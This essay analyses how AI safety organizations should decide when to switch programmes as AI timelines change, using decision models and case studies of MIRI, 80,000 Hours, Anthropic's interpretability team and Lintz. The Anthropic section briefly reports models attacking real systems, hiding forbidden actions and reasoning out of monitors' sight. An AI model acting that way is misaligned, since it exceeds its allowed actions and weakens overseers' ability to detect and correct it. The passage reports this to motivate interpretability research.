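Asking other organizations what they plan to do takes only a few phone calls, but the answers can mislead if everyone asks at once. Suppose all ten ask in the same week and hear that nobody has switched. Each may conclude that near-term work is neglected, and all ten then switch to it. It helps if they answer in an agreed order, or make conditional promises such as "we will switch unless six others already have". Irving warns that AI companies rarely act on the ambiguous, strategic evidence that a conditional pause would depend on. Safety organizations should find it easier to act on their conditional promises, since they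 only need to know what ten groups are working on, but somebody has to keep track of that.

Funders can also pay some organizations to continue long-build work. At p = 0.45, keeping three of the ten on it raises the field's extra value by 17%, from 3.60 to 4.22. At p = 0.60, keeping one raises it by 5%, and that one achieves about a third of what all ten would in long-build work (√0.1 ≈ 0.32).

The funder has to commit the money in advance, because the grant will look most wasteful when everyone else is leaving. Some of the money will go to groups that would have stayed anyway, and a group with guaranteed funding has less reason to notice if its programme is failing. The funder can limit both problems by reviewing how well the programme is run without reopening the question of timelines each year. It should probably first offer the grant to organizations whose networks would take longest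 to rebuild.

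## Testing a switching rule and judging past switches

Leaders who have chosen thresholds need to know whether those thresholds depend on numbers they can't defend. The invented organization can test this using its position after METR's report, when it was running the long-build programme at p = 0.60. On the same illustrative numbers, switching now is worth 6.60, waiting a year for a reading that is right 80% of the time is worth 6.19, and never switching is worth 4.40, so the organization should switch now.

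### Changing one input at a time

The leaders change one input, keep the others fixed, and note the value at which the advice reverses:

| Input | Value used | Waiting a year beats switching now | Never switching beats switching now |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Credence p | 0.60 | Below 0.55 | Below 0.42 |
| Cost of the late error | 8 | Below 6.5 | Below 4.3 |
| Cost of the early error | 4 | Above 5.2 | Above 9.5 |
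| Switching cost | 1 | Above 1.9 | Above 3.2 |
| Reliability of the reading | 80% | Above 90% | |
| Time until the reading | 12 months | Under 8 months | |

The case against never switching is robust. Switching too early, for example, would have to be more than twice as bad as the leaders think to overturn it. The choice between switching now and waiting a year is much less secure, because it depends on whether the loss from switching too early is 4 or 5.2, and few people could tell those apart.

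A reversal point matters only if it is plausible. The switching cost would have to nearly double to reverse the advice, but leaders who have never closed a programme could easily underestimate it by that much. The advice would also reverse if their credence fell to 0.55, which would happen if they put the chance that METR's measurement is uninformative at 62% instead of 50%. It would reverse too if a reading were due in six months, and they can probably find out the due date by email.

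Small errors can also combine to reverse the advice. Waiting becomes slightly better than switching if p is 0.57, the loss from the late error is 7.5, and the loss from the early error is 4.3, although none of these changes would do so alone.

### Running the rule on evidence that reverses

A rule must also work when the evidence changes direction. AI Futures Project subtitled its April 2026 forecast "We told you we'd be updating in both directions!" But the real forecasts are only one possible sequence, and if leaders tune their thresholds to it, the rule may not work on any other.

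The leaders can instead list every possible sequence of readings. Suppose the organization starts in the long-build programme at p = 0.30 and gets a reading at the start of each of the three years, which gives eight possible sequences. For each sequence in each world, the leaders add up the organization's losses relative to running the right programme from the start, including 1 unit for every switch. They then average the losses, weighted by probability.

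| Rule | Average loss | Worst loss, short world / later world | Average number of switches | Average delay in the short world | Average loss if readings are right only 60% of the time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One threshold at 1/3 | 1.51 | 8.0 / 5.7 | 0.66 | 8 months | 2.89 |
| Switch above 0.417, return below 0.25 | 1.41 | 8.0 / 5.0 | 0.54 | 6 months | 2.70 |
| Switch above 0.70, return below 0.25 | 1.67 | 8.0 / 3.7 | 0.22 | 21 months | 2.34 |
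| Never switch | 2.40 | 8.0 / 0 | 0 | 36 months | 2.40 |

Delay here means the time an organization spends on long-build work when transformative AI is close. If timelines are short, the worst loss is the same under every rule, because misleading "slow" readings can keep the organization in the wrong programme for all three years.

If the readings are "fast", "slow", "fast", the single threshold causes three switches and the pair of thresholds causes one. The pair does worse on "fast", "slow", "slow" in the later world, where it keeps the organization in near-term work for an extra year. It then sends everyone back for the final year, a switch that gains 0.95 but loses 1. The test shows that the thresholds should have moved apart as the plan neared its end.

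The last column assumes that the leaders treat the readings as 80% reliable when they are actually 60% reliable. The pair of thresholds then does worse than never switching, and the most cautious rule does best. The pair of thresholds outperforms the most cautious rule only when reliability is above a little over 70%. The leaders should therefore find out how often their signal has been right before they argue about the exact thresholds.

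Readings can also be late or missing. Lifland and colleagues intended to update their forecasts regularly, but other publications and work on their model delayed the second-quarter forecast until mid-August. If the first of the three readings is missing, the average loss under the pair of thresholds rises from 1.41 to 1.87.

### Choosing without a credence

Leaders who say they can't defend any value of p could still use minimax regret, a rule that requires only the payoffs. Regret is the gap between what an organization achieves and what the best choice would have achieved in the same world. The rule is to choose the option whose largest possible regret is smallest.

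Let w be the share of staff on near-term work, with constant returns and no switching cost:

Regret if transformative AI arrives within three years: 10 − (2 + 8w) = 8(1 − w)

Regret if it arrives later or never: 8 − (8 − 4w) = 4w

A larger w lowers the first and raises the second, so the worse of the two is smallest when they are equal:

8(1 − w) = 4w, which gives w = 2/3

The organization puts two thirds of its effort, or about 13 people, into the near-term programme, and its regret is 2.67 in either world. Regret could reach 4 if everyone did near-term work and 8 if everyone did long-build work. With square-root returns, the near-term share changes little, to 64%, but the maximum regret falls to 1.6. If all staff start on long-build work and moving them all to near-term work reduces the payoff by 1 unit, the near-term share is 58% and the maximum regret is 2.92.

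The most common objection is that the rule does not respond to evidence, since it gives the same mix before and after METR's report. An organization that accepted Ord's credence of 0.10 would expect 5.5 from this mix and 7.4 from the long-build programme, so it would give up about a quarter of its expected value to avoid a regret it thought unlikely.

An option that the rule rejects can also change its recommendation. Suppose an all-or-nothing campaign is added, worth 16 in the short world and −10 in the later one. The rule rejects the campaign because its maximum regret is 18. But the campaign raises the best possible result in the short world from 10 to 16, which increases the regret of every other option in that world. The rule now assigns the whole staff to near-term work, with a maximum regret of 6. Adding the campaign would not affect an expected-value comparison of the original two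 programmes.

Leaders who reject every single value of p can often still accept a range. If they rule out anything below 0.10 or above 0.65, they can limit the largest expected loss within that range:

3.8 × (1 − w) = 2.8 × w, which gives w = 58%

The near-term programme leads by 3.8 at a credence of 0.65, and the long-build programme leads by 2.8 at 0.10. The largest expected loss is 1.6. If evidence narrowed the range to 0.35–0.65, the near-term programme would lead throughout, and everyone should work on it unless the losses from switching were too large. This approach seems better than pure minimax regret because it uses evidence without requiring an exact credence.

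### What the models leave out

A model with only two scenarios, summarised by a single probability p, can miss a change that should alter the decision. Suppose the long-build programme is worth 6 if transformative AI arrives in years four to ten and 10 if it arrives after that. With probabilities of 0.30, 0.35 and 0.35 for the three periods, the programme is worth 6.2, compared with 5.8 for near-term work. If 15 percentage points then move from the last period to the middle one, the programme is worth only 5.6. Near-term work is now the better choice, ignoring switching costs, even though p is still 0.30.

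The best strategy may be missing from the model because nobody has thought of it, and no switching threshold will reveal it. Leaders can partly allow for this by giving someone time to look for alternatives before each review.

The table undervalues work that changes the timeline, such as a campaign to slow AI down, because it treats p as fixed and leaves out how much better one world is than the other. Suppose a catastrophe is a loss of 1,000 units, as before, and is ten percentage points more likely in the short world. The later world is then worth 100 units more, so lowering p by one percentage point is worth 1 unit, which equals the loss from a full switch.

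A new result may show that a kind of work is more useful than previously thought, regardless of AI timelines. If the near-term payoffs rose from 10 and 4 to 12 and 5, the break-even credence would fall from 0.33 to 0.23 without any change in p. An organization that reviews only its timelines would miss this change.

### Whether invented payoffs mislead

One could object that all these numbers are made up, and that calculating with them makes guesses look like measurements. A board may trust "6.60 against 6.19" more than the guesses behind it, and leaders who already want to switch can adjust the payoffs until switching scores higher.

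A decision assumes payoffs even if nobody writes them down. Leaving aside switching costs, an organization that stays with long-build work at p = 0.60 is acting as if the early error were at least 1.5 times as bad as the late one. If its leaders think the late error is worse, their decision contradicts their own view.

That answers the objection to using numbers at all, but not the objection to reporting them so exactly. The errors anyone should expect could erase the gap of 0.41 between switching now and waiting, but most of them would not erase the gap of 2.2 between switching now and never switching. Leaders should report the conclusions that hold despite such errors, and fill in the payoffs before anyone works out which programme those payoffs favour.

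### MIRI turns to policy

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest groups working on AI alignment, changed its strategy in 2023 and explained the change in January 2024. MIRI listed three objectives: an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI, communication with a broad audience, and research. It expected the first two to take priority over research.

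MIRI gave two main reasons. It had lost hope that anyone would solve alignment in time, and the public and policymakers had responded better than it expected to warnings about extinction. For example, an article in *TIME* by its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky was the magazine's most-read page for a week. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) gives the same two reasons.

Timelines were mainly background to MIRI's switch. MIRI already expected AI soon, although GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 made some of its staff more pessimistic. In a poll of most of its researchers in autumn 2023, the median forecast for AGI was nine years away and the mean was 14.6. In the payoff table, the value of research had fallen and the value of policy work had risen, while p had changed much less. The decision still depended partly on timelines, as the words "in time" imply, because alignment research would be worth more if there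 were longer to do it.

MIRI was still supporting some alignment research in December 2024 (MIRI, 2024), and research could also support its policy goals. It didn't estimate the resources the change took. In December 2020, Nate Soares of MIRI wrote that the research push begun in 2017 had "largely failed", and the organization spent much of 2021 and 2022 looking for a better plan. The running example allows three people two months for that step. Changing over also took up much of 2024, when MIRI was less visible in public than in 2023.

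One person at MIRI dissented in the update. They agreed with a short-term push on policy, but thought MIRI's greater advantage in the longer run was in research. Over the next one to three years, they expected more from influencing AI companies than from regulation. A reader objected more strongly, saying that MIRI would probably fail politically while discouraging people from technical research.

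By its own account, MIRI has changed direction many times. It set out in 2000 to speed up the arrival of smarter-than-human AI, turned to alignment in about 2003, and later moved through community building and two research agendas. These changes weren't whipsaw, because MIRI didn't keep returning to strategies it had left. Its present strategy depends little on exactly when smarter-than-human AI arrives. MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) does not rule out AI more capable than any human within a year or two, and says a wait of two decades would be moderately surprising.

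### 80,000 Hours narrows its focus

80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, had ranked AI as the most pressing problem since 2016 but also covered many others. In *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025), it announced that its new work would focus on AGI. Its first reason was that AGI might arrive much sooner than most of its staff would have predicted five years earlier. It also argued that few people were working on the risks and that there was a chance to act before laws and norms became fixed.

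The organization's change was closer to reweighting than to a full switch. It kept its existing articles and podcasts online, went ahead with a nearly finished book, and continued to list jobs in other fields, though with a higher bar. It planned to produce few new articles on topics unrelated to AGI, and to do little or no research on careers in other fields. The size of the change varied by programme, because listing a job in another field takes less away from AI work than writing an article on another subject, and because the advising team had already been giving priority to people interested in AI.

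It acknowledged one downside, that the areas it left would become more neglected, and invited others to start careers organizations for them. It described the shift as "taking a bet" that might not work out, but it thought the bet was right given what it knew.

In its original announcement, 80,000 Hours said AGI was plausible by 2030. Some time after January 2026, it changed this to "within the next decade" and explained that it now considered 2030–2035 more likely than any time before 2030, though it gave neither period most of its credence. It didn't change its strategy. The new dates could fall within a sensible zone of inaction, since it had said in advance that its threshold for changing course would be reasonably high. A later date may even help career advice, because people need years to train. 80,000 Hours was choosing between AI and other causes, and a delay of a few years doesn't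 obviously favour the other causes.

Outsiders can't easily check this, however. A commenter on the announcement, untanglerfish, had asked for public commitments to return to a broader focus if, for example, AI investment fell below a stated amount or models failed a chosen benchmark by 2030. 80,000 Hours had promised to identify signs that the plan was going wrong. A published list of those signs would have let readers see whether the new forecast came close to any of them. The organization hasn't abandoned other causes entirely. Its *How to use your career to mitigate AI risk*, updated in September 2026, still links to its pages on pandemics, factory farming and climate change.

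### Anthropic's interpretability team shortens its horizon

Interpretability research tries to explain what happens inside AI models. Anthropic's interpretability team had mainly pursued a long-term plan to understand a model's mechanisms fully by breaking it into parts. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) says the team had shifted over the previous year towards research likely to help safety work immediately or within six to 18 months.

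Lindsey's reasons are mostly about what safety work needs now. Models have attacked real systems and tried to hide forbidden actions, and investigators need to know why. Reading a model's written reasoning is also becoming a less reliable way to catch problems. Claude Mythos 5.2, for instance, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Tools that inspect a model's internal activity are therefore more valuable, whether transformative AI is two years away or ten.

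Shorter timelines could have produced the same shift, so an outsider who saw only the new priorities might wrongly infer that the team's timelines had shortened. The team still does basic research on how models think and generalize. It probably lost less by switching than MIRI did, because it stayed in the same company and field and made the change over about a year. In December 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* described a similar shift at Google DeepMind. Since two leading teams have moved the same way, a funder might now ask who is still trying to understand models fully.

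### Lintz's call to rethink plans

In *The Game Board has been Flipped*, published in January, Lintz (2025) urged the whole field to reconsider its work. Shorter timelines were one of seven reasons. The others were Donald Trump's presidency, models that improve by computing for longer before they answer, the Chinese company DeepSeek's cheap and open models, spending on data centres, more use of AI inside the companies that build it, and the absence of safety from mainstream debate. Lintz thought that together these made many governance strategies obsolete.

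Several of the reasons would justify new plans even if timelines had stayed the same. For example, a policy written for a Democratic administration needs rewriting under a Republican one. Other reasons have opposite effects. Open models help researchers outside AI companies, but those researchers lose access when companies keep their best models in-house.

Lintz argued that just a 30% credence in timelines under four years could justify making short timelines a top priority, partly because work on them often takes little away from work on longer ones. In the running example, 30% is slightly below the break-even credence, but it would be enough if near-term work carried over to longer timelines as well as Greenblatt expects and little was lost in switching. So the argument depends on the claim about carryover at least as much as on the 30%.

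### Judging a switch by what people knew

Lintz's call could have looked premature by December 2025, when Kokotajlo had moved his forecast later, and far-sighted by November 2026. The quality of the advice hadn't changed, because it depended on the evidence and options available in January 2025.

The outcome of a switch is only weak evidence about whether the decision was sound. Suppose careful leaders switch when the chance of transformative AI within three years is really 60%, and careless ones switch when it is only 30%. An observer who starts out thinking a group's leaders are equally likely to be careful or careless should raise the probability that they were careful to 67% if transformative AI arrives in that time, and lower it to 36% if it doesn't. Even careful leaders would look mistaken 40% of the time, when switching would leave them 5 units worse off than staying put in the running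 example.

Judging a switch by its outcome is especially unfair when the new strategy was always unlikely to succeed. MIRI said at the outset that its policy efforts were very unlikely to succeed, though more likely than any other plan it knew of. It was still campaigning in November 2026, when rcc (2026), in *rcc's Shortform*, criticized its new advertisement for giving no reason why superintelligence would threaten people. The lack of a global halt after nearly three years is what MIRI predicted, so it is little evidence of whether the switch was wise. The criticism of the advertisement is about how well MIRI is carrying out the strategy, which is a separate question from whether it was right to adopt it.

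If a campaign succeeded in delaying transformative AI, the technology would not arrive when expected, and critics could mistake the warning for a false alarm.

A fair review therefore needs a record, made at the time of the decision, of the credence, the payoffs, the best option the leaders rejected, the evidence that would have changed their minds, and any dissents. For example, MIRI's dissenter compared AI companies with regulation over one to three years. A reviewer could now start to check that comparison by looking at which policies companies and regulators have adopted and whether anyone from MIRI influenced them.
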